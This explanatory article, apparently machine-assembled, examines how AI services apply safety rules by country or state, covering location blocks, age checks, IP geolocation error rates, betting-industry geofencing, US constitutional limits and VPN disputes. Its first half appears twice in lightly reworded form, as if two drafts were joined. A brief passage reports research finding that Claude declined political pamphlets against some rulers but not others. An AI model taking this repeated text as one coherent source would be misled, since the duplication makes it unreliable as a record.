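# Can safety rules for AI models be enforced country by country?

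## What does it mean for an AI model to follow different safety rules in different countries?

Gemini, Google's chatbot, will edit an uploaded home video for users in much of the United States but not for users in Germany.

An AI model that follows different safety rules in different countries shows jurisdiction-specific safety behaviour, meaning that its service applies a refusal, restriction, warning or check only to users in certain countries or states. This usually arises because laws on what AI may do differ from place to place, while a single chatbot serves nearly all of those places. A provider (the company that runs the service, whether or not it trained the underlying model) can respond to a strict local law by changing the product for everyone or only for the people the law covers. When Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to restrict ChatGPT, *How states could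 effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) noted that its developer, OpenAI, could do either. Companies often choose the narrower change, and people disagree about how much it protects anyone.

### Four forms

The bluntest way to follow a local rule is to withdraw the whole service from that place. Ash, an app marketed as AI for therapy, did this in Illinois in 2025 after the state banned AI therapy. People there could no longer set up a profile and instead saw a pop-up about the state's policy, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Governments can also block a service themselves, as Malaysia and Indonesia did in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

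A provider can also leave the service running and remove a feature, as Google has done with video. Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* lists the places where users cannot upload a video for editing: the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and "some US states", which Google does not name. According to *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, Google's developer guide to the same family of tools, Europeans can still edit a video that the model generated, but they cannot upload their own footage or upload and edit images of minors. Both limits apply to material that may show real people, which suggests that Google is worried about deepfakes or privacy, though this is a guess.

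In the third form, the feature stays available, but the service refuses certain outputs. According to a reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, any people in videos generated by Veo, an earlier Google video generator, must be adults in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. Such rules can also block images that contain no people. In *Blocked images although they contain no human*, another forum user, Basauri, uploaded a cartoon hen and then a fountain topped with a lion statue, and each time got the message "Images containing humans are not permitted for video generation in your country". A Google representative replied that in those regions the block also covers human-like features in pictures without humans. In January 2026, xAI announced that Grok would refuse, in certain locations, edits that put real people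 in revealing clothing, as the Associated Press reported in *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

Finally, a provider can impose an extra requirement on users in one country without refusing them anything. People in Italy must prove their age by a deadline to keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that an outside firm, Persona, runs the check, which may involve a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI deactivates the accounts of users who miss the deadline. To recover an account, a user aged 13 to 17 needs a parent or guardian to complete the verification, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*. An added requirement can therefore lead to a withdrawal of service for users who never complete the check.

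A chatbot can treat countries differently without applying different rules to users in each one. WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) relays an Associated Press report on research by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III when asked, but declined to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader. A bias of this sort may matter a good deal, but it depends on the ruler named in the request and involves no check of the user's location. The pattern was also uneven. When the researchers asked for opinions of governments and leaders, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) records no significant difference in refusal rates between permissive and repressive ones.

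### The model, the service and the user's address

The service built around an AI model, rather than the model itself, usually applies a country's safety rules, so one model can be used in rather different products. A model is a trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. People rarely use it directly. They use a service that adds accounts, age settings, standing instructions and often an output filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those that break a rule. Google applies such filters to both the prompt and the finished video, and notes that they "vary by region".

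All this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on computers the provider controls. The provider receives every request and has a chance to check where it came from. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download and run them. Requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer, so whoever runs the copy decides whether any country's rule applies.

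To apply a rule by place, a service has to estimate where each user is. A device connects to the internet through an IP address, a number that other machines use to send replies to it. Databases match ranges of these addresses to countries and regions, and looking up a user's address in one is called IP geolocation. A location block (also geoblock or geofence) denies a service, feature or output to users who appear to be in a given place. The service doesn't have to ask users where they are. The Google representative told Basauri that Google AI Studio, the company's website for developers, detects the country automatically and offers no way to choose another.

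The words "appear to be" matter in that definition because an address belongs to a connection, not a person. Colab, for example, is a Google service that lets people run code on remote machines. According to Google's *Available regions*, the regional limits on Google's AI tools depend on where the machine is, not where the Colab user is. A VPN, or virtual private network, relays a connection so that the user appears to be where the relay is. Using a VPN to reach a service from a place where it is restricted is evasion. Location estimates can also be wrong when nobody is evading anything.

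### Why the rules differ

Some of the differences between countries arise because governments act at different times. Few governments defend sexual deepfakes made without consent. But Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reports that when Indonesia blocked Grok over them in January 2026, on the grounds that they violate human rights, Britain was still moving to criminalise "nudification apps". A provider trying to obey every law at the time faced different laws on the same image.

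Countries' disagreement about speech, however, is about principle and is unlikely to go away. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reported that a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts in July 2025 for insulting the founder of the Turkish republic, the current president and religious values. The US constitution protects insults to a president.

Privacy laws differ between countries mostly in what they require of the company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and Italy's data protection authority pressed OpenAI on those grounds in 2023. ChatGPT returned to Italy that April with new notices about training data, an age tool at sign-up and a form for EU users to object to the use of their data for training, according to Fortune (2023). *A Longitudinal Measurement of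 Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared 74 successive versions of AI companies' privacy policies and found that regulators' actions and product launches were the main drivers of change. The edits were concentrated partly in passages written for particular countries or audiences.

US states have begun to regulate AI health advice differently. Illinois prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and drafting general messages, as AEI's *Illinois bans AI therapy* explains, and the ban doesn't cover meditation apps. Nevada prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. A chatbot can therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another because of how its maker describes it.

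Rules for children are growing in number fastest. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, three already in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. The laws share themes, such as telling users they are talking to a machine and having a protocol for users in crisis, but differ in which products they cover and exactly what a provider must do. New York has since gone further. Its governor signed a law in October 2026 that bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18 from 1 January, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. California's new rules require that parents be alerted when a child switches off safety settings.

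### Protection or display

Supporters of location blocks accept that some people get round them, but argue that they deter ordinary users. To evade a block, a person has to realise that it depends on location, find a VPN that works, perhaps pay for it, and keep using it. Many people who meet a refusal will not bother, and a rule that stops most casual use may prevent most of the harm even if it stops no determined user. Supporters also argue that location blocks let countries set their own rules. If a provider could not vary its service by place, it would have to apply the strictest law everywhere or ignore some laws altogether, and few people outside Turkey would want Turkish rules on insulting the president to govern their chatbot.

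AEI offers the Ash withdrawal as proof that the Illinois law "has already had an impact". The withdrawal changed what one company sells, but it doesn't show whether people in distress changed what they do. Sceptics hold that such restrictions mainly display compliance, and they predict that blocked users will go to another service that does not apply the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that Ash complained to its Illinois users of "misguided legislation" that had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots free to carry on. Ash has a commercial interest in saying so, but Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* came to much the same view without one. The gaps may also be deliberate. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules in ways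 that exempt some of their key products. A provider could then comply in full without changing the product most people use.

Sceptics fear regulatory theatre, which is compliance that a company can show to a regulator but that does little to reduce the harm the rule addresses. The term doesn't imply bad faith, because it is defined by the effects of compliance, and a company may sincerely believe its measures work. When ChatGPT returned to Italy in 2023, users shared screenshots that appeared to show a button asking them to confirm their age, which a twelve-year-old could also press. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that ticking a box of this kind will not satisfy newer British and Californian law. The selfie and ID check that OpenAI now runs in Italy is much harder to pass falsely, but it would protect few children if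 most of them signed up through a VPN or moved to a chatbot that doesn't ask their age.

I think the two camps are partly answering different questions, one about whether the block holds and the other about whether the harm falls.

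## What does it mean for an AI model to follow different safety rules in different countries?

Users in Germany cannot get Gemini, Google's chatbot, to edit a home video they upload, but it accepts the same request in much of the United States.

An AI model that follows different safety rules in different countries shows jurisdiction-specific safety behaviour, meaning a refusal, restriction, warning or check that an AI service applies only to users in certain countries or states. It usually arises because laws on what AI may do differ from place to place, while a single chatbot serves nearly all of those places. A provider (the company that runs the service, whether or not it trained the underlying model) can respond to a strict local law by changing the product for everybody or only for the people the law covers. When Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to restrict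 ChatGPT, Scribner (2026) noted in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that its developer, OpenAI, could do either. Companies often choose the narrower change, and people disagree about how much it protects anyone.

### Four forms

The bluntest way for a provider to follow local rules is to withdraw its whole service from the place that sets them. Ash, an app marketed as AI for therapy, did this in Illinois in 2025 after the state banned AI therapy. People there could no longer set up a profile and instead saw a pop-up about the state's policy, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). A government can also block a service itself, as Malaysia and Indonesia did in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026).

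A provider can also keep a service running in a country but remove a feature there, as Google has done with video editing. Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* says users cannot upload a video for editing in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and "some US states", which it does not name. Google's guide for developers, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, says users in Europe can still edit a video that the model generated, but they cannot upload their own footage, or upload and edit images of minors. Both limits apply to material that may show real people, which suggests that Google is worried about deepfakes or privacy, though this is a guess.

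In the third form, the feature stays available, but the service refuses certain outputs. A reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes such a rule for Veo, an earlier Google video generator: in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, generated videos may include people only if they are adults. Rules like this can also block images without people. In *Blocked images although they contain no human*, another forum user, Basauri, uploaded a cartoon hen and a fountain topped with a lion statue, and kept getting the message "Images containing humans are not permitted for video generation in your country". A staff member replied that the block in those regions extends to human-like features, even when the picture contains no human. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*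 (2026) reported that xAI announced in January 2026 that Grok would refuse, in some locations, to edit images to put real people in revealing clothing.

Finally, a provider can impose an extra requirement on users in one country without refusing them anything. People in Italy must prove their age to keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that an outside firm, Persona, runs the check, which may involve a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI deactivates the accounts of users who miss the deadline. To recover an account, a user aged 13 to 17 needs a parent or guardian to complete the verification, according to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*. These forms can therefore overlap, since a user in Italy who never completes the check loses the service.

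A chatbot that answers differently depending on which country a request is about is not necessarily following different rules in different countries. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III when asked, but declined to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader. WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) relays this comparison from the Associated Press, and the research is by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's decisions on content. The requests differed in the ruler they named, not in the location of the person asking. The pattern was also uneven. Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports no significant difference in refusal rates between permissive and repressive governments when the researchers asked for opinions of governments and leaders. A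 bias of this sort may matter a good deal, but it doesn't involve checking the user's location.

### The model, the service and the user's address

Often the service built around an AI model follows Italian or British rules, and the model itself does not. A model is a trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. People usually reach it through a service that adds accounts, age settings, standing instructions and often an output filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those that break a rule. Google applies such filters to both the prompt and the finished video, and notes that they "vary by region". Rather different products can therefore use the same model.

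All this assumes a hosted model, which runs on computers the provider controls. The provider receives every request and has a chance to check where it came from. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run. Requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer, so whoever runs the copy decides whether to apply any country's rules.

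To apply a rule only in certain places, a service has to estimate where each user is. A device connects to the internet through an IP address, a number that other machines use to send replies back to it. Databases match ranges of these addresses to countries and regions. Looking up a user's address in one of these databases is called IP geolocation. A location block (also called a geoblock or geofence) denies a service, feature or output to users who appear to be in a given place. The service can do this without asking the user anything. Google AI Studio, the company's website for developers, detects the user's country automatically and doesn't let users choose another, as the staff member told Basauri.

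The words "appear to be" matter in that definition because an address belongs to a connection, not a person. According to Google's *Available regions*, when people use Colab, a Google service for running code on remote machines, the regional limits on Google's AI tools depend on where the machine is, not where the user is. People can create the same mismatch deliberately with a VPN, or virtual private network, which relays a connection so that the user appears to be where the relay is. Using a VPN to reach a service from a place where it is restricted is evasion. Location estimates can also be wrong when nobody is evading anything.

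### Why the rules differ

Some safety rules differ between countries because governments act at different times. Few governments defend sexual deepfakes made without consent. But Fortune reported that in January 2026 Indonesia had already blocked Grok over them and called them a violation of human rights, while Britain was still moving to criminalise "nudification apps". A provider trying to obey every country's laws that month faced different laws on the same image.

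Countries disagree on principle about what speech to allow, and that disagreement is unlikely to go away. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting the founder of the Turkish republic, the current president and religious values, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The US constitution protects insults to a president.

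Privacy laws differ mostly in what they require of the company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and Italy's data protection authority pressed OpenAI on privacy in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT returned to Italy that April with new notices about training data, an age tool at sign-up and a form for EU users to object to the use of their data for training. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, compared 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies and found that regulators' actions and product launches were the main drivers of change. Some of the edits were concentrated in passages for particular countries or audiences.

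US states have begun to set different rules for AI health advice. Illinois requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, through AI or otherwise. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and drafting general messages, according to AEI's *Illinois bans AI therapy*, and the ban does not cover meditation guides such as Calm. Scribner notes that Nevada forbids AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. A chatbot's legality can therefore depend on the state and partly on how its maker describes it.

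Rules to protect children are multiplying quickly. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, three already in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. The laws share themes, such as telling users they are talking to a machine and having a protocol for users in crisis, but differ in which products they cover and exactly what a provider must do. New York has since gone further with a law, signed in October 2026, that bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18 from 1 January, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. California's new rules require that parents be alerted when a child switches off safety settings. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list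 of services subject to tougher safety rules, as CNA's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported.

### Protection or display

One argument for location blocks is that they deter ordinary users, even if some people get round them. To evade a block, a person has to realise that it depends on location, find a VPN that works, perhaps pay for it, and keep using it. Many people will not bother, and a rule that stops most casual use may prevent much of the harm even if it stops no determined user. Another argument is that location blocks let countries govern themselves. If a provider could not vary its service by place, it would have to apply the strictest law everywhere or ignore some laws, and few people outside Turkey would want their chatbot to follow Turkish rules on insulting the president.

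AEI offers the Ash withdrawal as a sign that the Illinois law "has already had an impact". The law did change what one company sells, but the withdrawal doesn't show whether it changed what people in distress do. Sceptics hold that such restrictions mainly display compliance. Ash told Illinois users that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots free, as Fortune (2025) reported. Ash has a commercial interest in saying so, but Popular Science made much the same prediction in its headline, *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*. Both describe displacement, in which blocked users move to another service that does not apply the rule. The gaps in the rules may be deliberate. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules in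 ways that exempt some of their key products. A provider could then comply in full without changing the product most people use.

The sceptics' charge is regulatory theatre, meaning compliance that a company can show a regulator but that does little to reduce the harm the rule addresses. Because the definition depends on effects, it may apply even to a company acting in good faith. When ChatGPT returned to Italy in 2023, screenshots that users shared appeared to show a button asking them to confirm their age, which a twelve-year-old could press. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that ticking a box of this kind is not enough where companies face laws such as Britain's Online Safety Act. The selfie and ID check that OpenAI now uses in Italy is much harder to cheat, but even that would protect few children if most of them signed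 up through a VPN or moved to a chatbot with no age check.

The two camps are partly answering different questions, one about whether the block holds and the other about whether the harm falls. Four tests keep these apart:

1. Does the rule reach the users it covers? The provider has to recognise who is in the place, and the law has to cover the services that people there actually use.
2. Do they stay reached? Evasion and displacement both undo a block after it has worked once, and displacement needs no technical skill.
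3. Does the harm arise where the user is? Bad therapeutic advice hurts the person who reads it. A fake nude hurts the person it depicts, who may live in a country that forbids such images while the user who made it sits in one that does not.
4. Can the state detect and punish a breach? New York's attorney general will be able to sue chatbot developers for damages, and even to seek the shutdown of the chatbot. That threat means less to a company with no staff, money or customers in reach.

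A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a provider can locate its users perfectly and still do nothing for a victim who lives abroad.

The Illinois ban on AI therapy is easier to enforce in some respects than in others. The therapy app Ash turns people away at sign-up if it can tell they are in Illinois. The weak point seems to be that they can open a general-purpose chatbot instead, without needing a VPN. It helps the state that the person who gets the bad advice is the user, who is in Illinois. Violations are easier to detect in some products than in others. An inspector in Chicago can download a therapy app and see whether it opens, but when a general chatbot drifts into something like therapy, it does so in a private conversation with no label an inspector could search for.

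## How does a service know where a user is?

To turn people away in Illinois, the therapy app Ash has to work out which users are there. Online services usually start with the user's IP address, which is a good guide to the country but much less reliable for the state. To locate users more reliably, a provider has to ask for information that many would rather not share.

### From an address to a place

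The provider's software looks up the IP address of each incoming request in a geolocation database, which returns a country and usually a region, a city and a pair of coordinates. The software then applies any rule the provider has set for that place, such as requiring proof of age in Italy.

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database gives every IP address in a range the same location. The firms that compile these databases infer each location from indirect evidence. The oldest kind is the public register of who holds each block of IP addresses, but *IPGeoAI* (2026) notes that an organisation's registered address is often far from its equipment. A company with its head office in Chicago may use its IP addresses in Denver. The firms therefore add corrections from users, data from partner companies and data they mine from other sources.

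Location databases usually identify the right country. Nabi and colleagues tested four widely used databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, all from devices whose location they knew. Some were measurement probes whose hosts had reported their coordinates, and the rest were computers running speed tests in schools. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. Many of the mistakes were between neighbouring countries, such as Germany and France, but two of the databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

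*A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) reported that vendors already claimed at least 97% accuracy at the country level. These claims were hard to check. Shavitt and Zilberman tried in 2011 and concluded that no database came close to its advertised accuracy, according to *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019). The databases have probably improved a good deal since then, although the two tests used different addresses.

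The 1% figure likely still understates the error rate for a provider that has to enforce a rule. Nabi and colleagues excluded addresses that turned up in more than one place, because these probably belonged to VPNs or to networks that share addresses among customers. That was sensible for a study of databases, but a chatbot's users include people on those connections.

Within a country, accuracy depends heavily on the type of connection. The study measured errors in kilometres, not how often a database named the wrong state. On fixed networks, such as home broadband, the median error was between 3 and 16 km, depending on the database, which is accurate enough to identify the state in most of Illinois. On mobile networks it was between 179 and 207 km. New Jersey is about 110 km across at its widest, so an error of that size can easily put a phone in the wrong state.

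Lookups may be more accurate than that for American phones. Only about 1% of the probes were on mobile networks, so most of the mobile data came from the schools, which the researchers had added to cover poorer countries. Location errors exceeded 100 km for 8 to 22% of observations in the Americas, but for 66 to 72% in Africa. A provider also can't easily tell which of its lookups are unreliable. One vendor, MaxMind, publishes a radius within which it expects the device to be, but the device was outside it in 51% of cases.

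### Why the lookup goes wrong

Mobile operators have far more customers than public addresses, so they make many phones share an address. They send the traffic through a limited number of gateways, which may be far from the phones. About 70% of the mobile address ranges that Nabi and colleagues examined covered devices more than 100 km apart, so no single location can be right for all of them. The four databases were about equally inaccurate on mobile networks, even though their makers use different methods. Paying for better data seems to help little. The commercial version of one database had the same median error on mobile networks, 186 km, as the free one.

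A VPN can mislead a provider about where a user is even when the database locates the relay's address correctly. Some privacy tools obscure location less. Apple's Private Relay hides a user's address from websites but substitutes one from the same general area or, if the user prefers, one that matches only the country and time zone. With the second setting, a provider can still apply a rule for the whole United States but may not be able to apply one for Illinois.

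A service can get a traveller's location wrong even when the traveller isn't hiding it. A German visitor to New York who joins the hotel's Wi-Fi gets an American IP address. When the same phone switches to its German SIM card, the mobile network will often carry the traffic back to Germany before it reaches the open internet, so the visitor appears to be in Germany. A chatbot that edits home videos for users in the United States but not in Germany could accept a request over the hotel Wi-Fi and refuse the same one over the mobile network.

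### Present location, residence and nationality

Providers can look at other evidence, which the internet industry has collected for years for advertising, pricing and fraud detection. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *State Regulation of Online Behavior*, list GPS, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile-phone towers alongside the IP address as the main ways to locate a device. They also describe a case in which a court upheld a Connecticut gift-card law partly because online sellers could identify Connecticut customers by their credit-card billing addresses. Unlike a GPS reading, a billing address doesn't show where the customer's device is at the time of the sale.

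| Signal | What it is evidence of | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection is now | VPNs, mobile gateways, roaming |
| GPS, Wi-Fi networks, phone towers | Where the device is now | Software can fake the reading, and someone else may be holding the device |
| Payment card | Where the cardholder lives | People move, or use another person's card |
| App-store region | Where the user set up the account | Many people keep the old region after a move |
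| Phone number | Which country issued the number | People take their numbers abroad |
| Identity document | Nationality, or residence if it shows an address | It is no evidence of where the holder is today |

Suppose a woman with an Italian passport and phone number lives in Chicago and opens a therapy app while visiting Indiana. Her IP address and GPS reading place her in Indiana, her bank card places her in Illinois, and her passport and phone number connect her with Italy. All of these signals are accurate, but the app's maker can't choose among them until it knows whether the law protects people who are in Illinois or people who live there.

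The ban in the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* covers services offered "to the public in this State". This most naturally means that physical presence counts, so the app may talk to her on Saturday and must refuse her on Monday. However, *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, by the lawyers Ceriotti and Fowler, describes the act as covering therapy for "Illinois residents", which would include her all weekend. That may just be loose wording in a summary, but an app maker could easily make the same mistake in its code. The act also doesn't explain how a provider should establish where anyone is.

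*Internet and Mobile Gaming*, the New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's rules for online casinos, requires players to agree not to bet unless they are "physically present in New Jersey". A tourist from Nevada can therefore play online from a hotel in Atlantic City, while a New Jersey resident on holiday in California generally can't.

### Online betting, the strict case

US states license online gambling individually, so a betting company has to block people who may be a few hundred metres from a legal customer. New Jersey requires a location check at login and further checks at intervals the regulator approves. The system must refuse bets while the player is outside the permitted area. For one type of game, the boundary is the edge of the casino hotel's property, and guests may play by the swimming pool but not in the parking garage.

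Maryland's testing rules are more detailed. Maryland State Lottery and Gaming Control Agency's *Geolocation Systems* (2025) requires an approved laboratory to try every year to place bets from inside the state, from various distances outside it, and while crossing the border. The system must check again as soon as the player's IP address changes. It must also detect remote desktop software, which would let a person in Virginia operate a computer in Baltimore. Licensees must keep adding current detection tools and let the regulator inspect the system on request.

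An IP address alone could not meet these standards. Betting companies have the player's device report nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone towers, as GeoComply's *Internet gambling off to good start in New Jersey* describes. GeoComply sells location checks to most of New Jersey's online casinos. Its chief executive said the system wrongly refused about one in ten legitimate players when the state opened its market in 2013. After a year, the regulator reported a 98% success rate, according to GGB News' *New Jersey Reports on One Year of Online Gaming*. Many of the early rejections were of players close to the state border. The 98% seems to be the share of honest players whom the system let in, and if so, it doesn't measure how many cheats got through.

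Some penalties imposed by gambling regulators show how users have faked their location. Associated Press (2019) reported that New Jersey fined Gaming Innovation Group, a technology supplier, $25,000 after a gambler in Nevada opened the site's code in a browser and changed the location it reported. The gambler lost $29. The regulator faulted the supplier for not making sure that its own server made the final decision, which in effect let the player's computer verify its own location. Any AI service that relies on a location sent by the user's device runs the same risk. New Jersey had also ordered a Californian man to hand over more than $90,000 from accounts he had used from outside the state.

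Vendors publish much larger numbers. GGB News reported that in about ten weeks, GeoComply blocked 750,000 attempts from outside the Canadian province of Ontario by people with disguised IP addresses, and another 78,000 that used location-faking software. For Alaska, GeoComply (2025) reported 126,933 blocked checks over sixteen months, about six for each of the 20,313 betting accounts it identified there. These figures count attempts, not people, and one person can make dozens. Some of the Alaskans may have opened an app at home that works when they travel. GeoComply also has a commercial reason to show that there is a lot to block, and nobody can count the attempts it missed.

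Even a perfectly accurate phone location doesn't show who is holding the phone. The podcaster Bill Simmons mentioned on air that he had given his betting login to his daughter's boyfriend, and FanDuel voided the bets, according to *FanDuel Voided Bill Simmons's Bets After He Admitted Proxy Betting* (Tupikova, 2026). The case came to light only because he admitted it publicly. Massachusetts regulators were still dealing with it in November, along with location errors at another company, BetMGM, according to *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses* (2026).

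So a state border can be enforced online to a fairly high standard if somebody pays for it. This is easier in betting because the operator needs a licence it can lose, customers must open accounts to play, and the operator can withhold winnings from anyone who lied about their location. A free chatbot often has none of these conditions, and its provider would have to build the checks without betting revenue to fund them.

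### At the state line

West Wendover, Nevada, and Wendover, Utah, are practically one town with a state border through it. Nevada bars companies from offering AI systems programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Utah allows mental health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are not human, and it restricts what their makers may do with users' information, according to DLA Piper (2025). A GPS reading can probably show which side of the border a phone is on, but an address database can't be relied on to do so.

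American courts once thought that this kind of problem ruled out state laws for the internet. The US constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not burden such trade too heavily, a doctrine called the Dormant Commerce Clause. In 1997 a federal court used it to strike down a New York law against sending minors sexual material online. The court called the internet "wholly insensitive to geographic distinctions" and reasoned that New York's law would in practice bind websites everywhere. A year earlier the legal scholars David Johnson and David Post had argued that governments could not stop electronic messages at their borders.

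Goldsmith and Volokh think the law should change to reflect what websites can now do. If a website can tell which state its visitors are in, it can obey California's law for Californians without changing anything for everyone else. They rely on cases in which courts reasoned this way. A California law requiring captions on videos could be applied to CNN, because CNN could switch captions on for California alone and was already serving different home pages to different countries. Online merchants complained that Kentucky's price-gouging law would force them to lower prices nationwide, since Amazon made them set one price for the whole country. The court answered that the nationwide effect came from Amazon's choice, not Kentucky's law. A New Jersey court upheld the state's limits on online gambling, which depended on location software.

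Goldsmith and Volokh accept that location checks are imperfect and that people can evade them, so they want the law to require only reasonable efforts. Later in 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of the farms are elsewhere. Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2023) that this decision supports their view.

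Their argument is persuasive on whether a state may make such rules, but it is easier to apply to CNN than to a small AI company. CNN loses little if it shows captions to a few people in Nevada, whereas a therapy app that wrongly admits people in Illinois risks a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois act contains no defence for a provider that made reasonable efforts. The penalty does depend on the harm done and the circumstances, so the department that enforces the act could reduce it for a company that tried to comply. Even so, a cautious company has reason to block too widely, for example by refusing phones near the border or anyone whose location is in doubt. People in Indiana would then lose the service because of Illinois law.

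States are increasingly able to demand location blocks in court. On 1 September 2026, a Michigan court ordered Kalshi, which runs a market for betting on future events, to geofence the state or face a penalty of $500,000 a day, according to *Michigan Orders Kalshi to Geofence and Raises the Penalty* (Tupikova, 2026). The penalty, up from $120,000 in a temporary July order, is large enough to justify spending on good location checks.

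### What stricter checks cost users

New Jersey's gamblers must agree to have their location recorded, and they may not let anyone else use their accounts. Many will see that as a fair exchange for a legal bet, but a person who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts has more reason to object. To enforce a state border as strictly as betting services do, a therapy chatbot would have to collect that person's precise location, and perhaps a name, and might store both with the conversation. Some people would close the app when first asked. Those who stayed would be exposed if the records leaked or a court ordered the company to produce them.

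Wrong refusals also matter more here than in gambling, because a gambler who is turned away misses a bet, while someone turned away from a lawful mental health service could get no help that evening. At a 2% failure rate, which is what New Jersey's 98% success rate implies, a service with a million legitimate users would turn away 20,000 of them.

A provider can make its checks less intrusive by asking for more evidence only when the first signal is doubtful. It might accept an ordinary home broadband IP address and request a GPS reading only from phones near a border. This spares most users, but people whose connections look unusual, most obviously VPN users, would face the extra checks.

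### The disputes over VPNs

In 2026 several governments focused on VPNs, mainly because of age checks on pornography and social media. According to Jones (2026), in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try*, Utah has tried to make adult websites potentially liable when minors use a VPN to get round an age check, and British regulators have been struggling with the same problem. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that nine in ten of the adult sites Australians visit most now check ages, then announced that it would look at whether those sites let users bypass the checks with VPNs. The regulator said sites "must take reasonable steps" against such workarounds, a statement Mike Masnick quoted in a July article attacking the policy on the technology blog Techdirt.

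The regulators have a simple case, because an age check that applies only in Australia does little to protect a fourteen-year-old who can use a VPN to appear to be in New Zealand. Websites can recognise many commercial VPNs by their widely known addresses, and streaming companies have blocked them for years to protect film rights. Some state betting rules already require operators to refuse anyone who disguises their location. It's hard to explain why a site should make that effort to protect film rights but not children. The Utah and Australian measures also put the duty on websites, so they don't make it an offence to use a VPN.

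Critics reply that the measures won't work and will do harm. Carl Dong, who runs a VPN company called Obscura, told Jones that anyone can set up a private VPN in ten minutes for $4, and that restrictions will push casual users from audited services to free ones that make money by selling their data. Another interviewee pointed out that even China, with far more control over its networks, struggles to enforce its VPN bans. Masnick objects that the regulator is treating VPNs, one of the best privacy tools ordinary people have, as a compliance problem.

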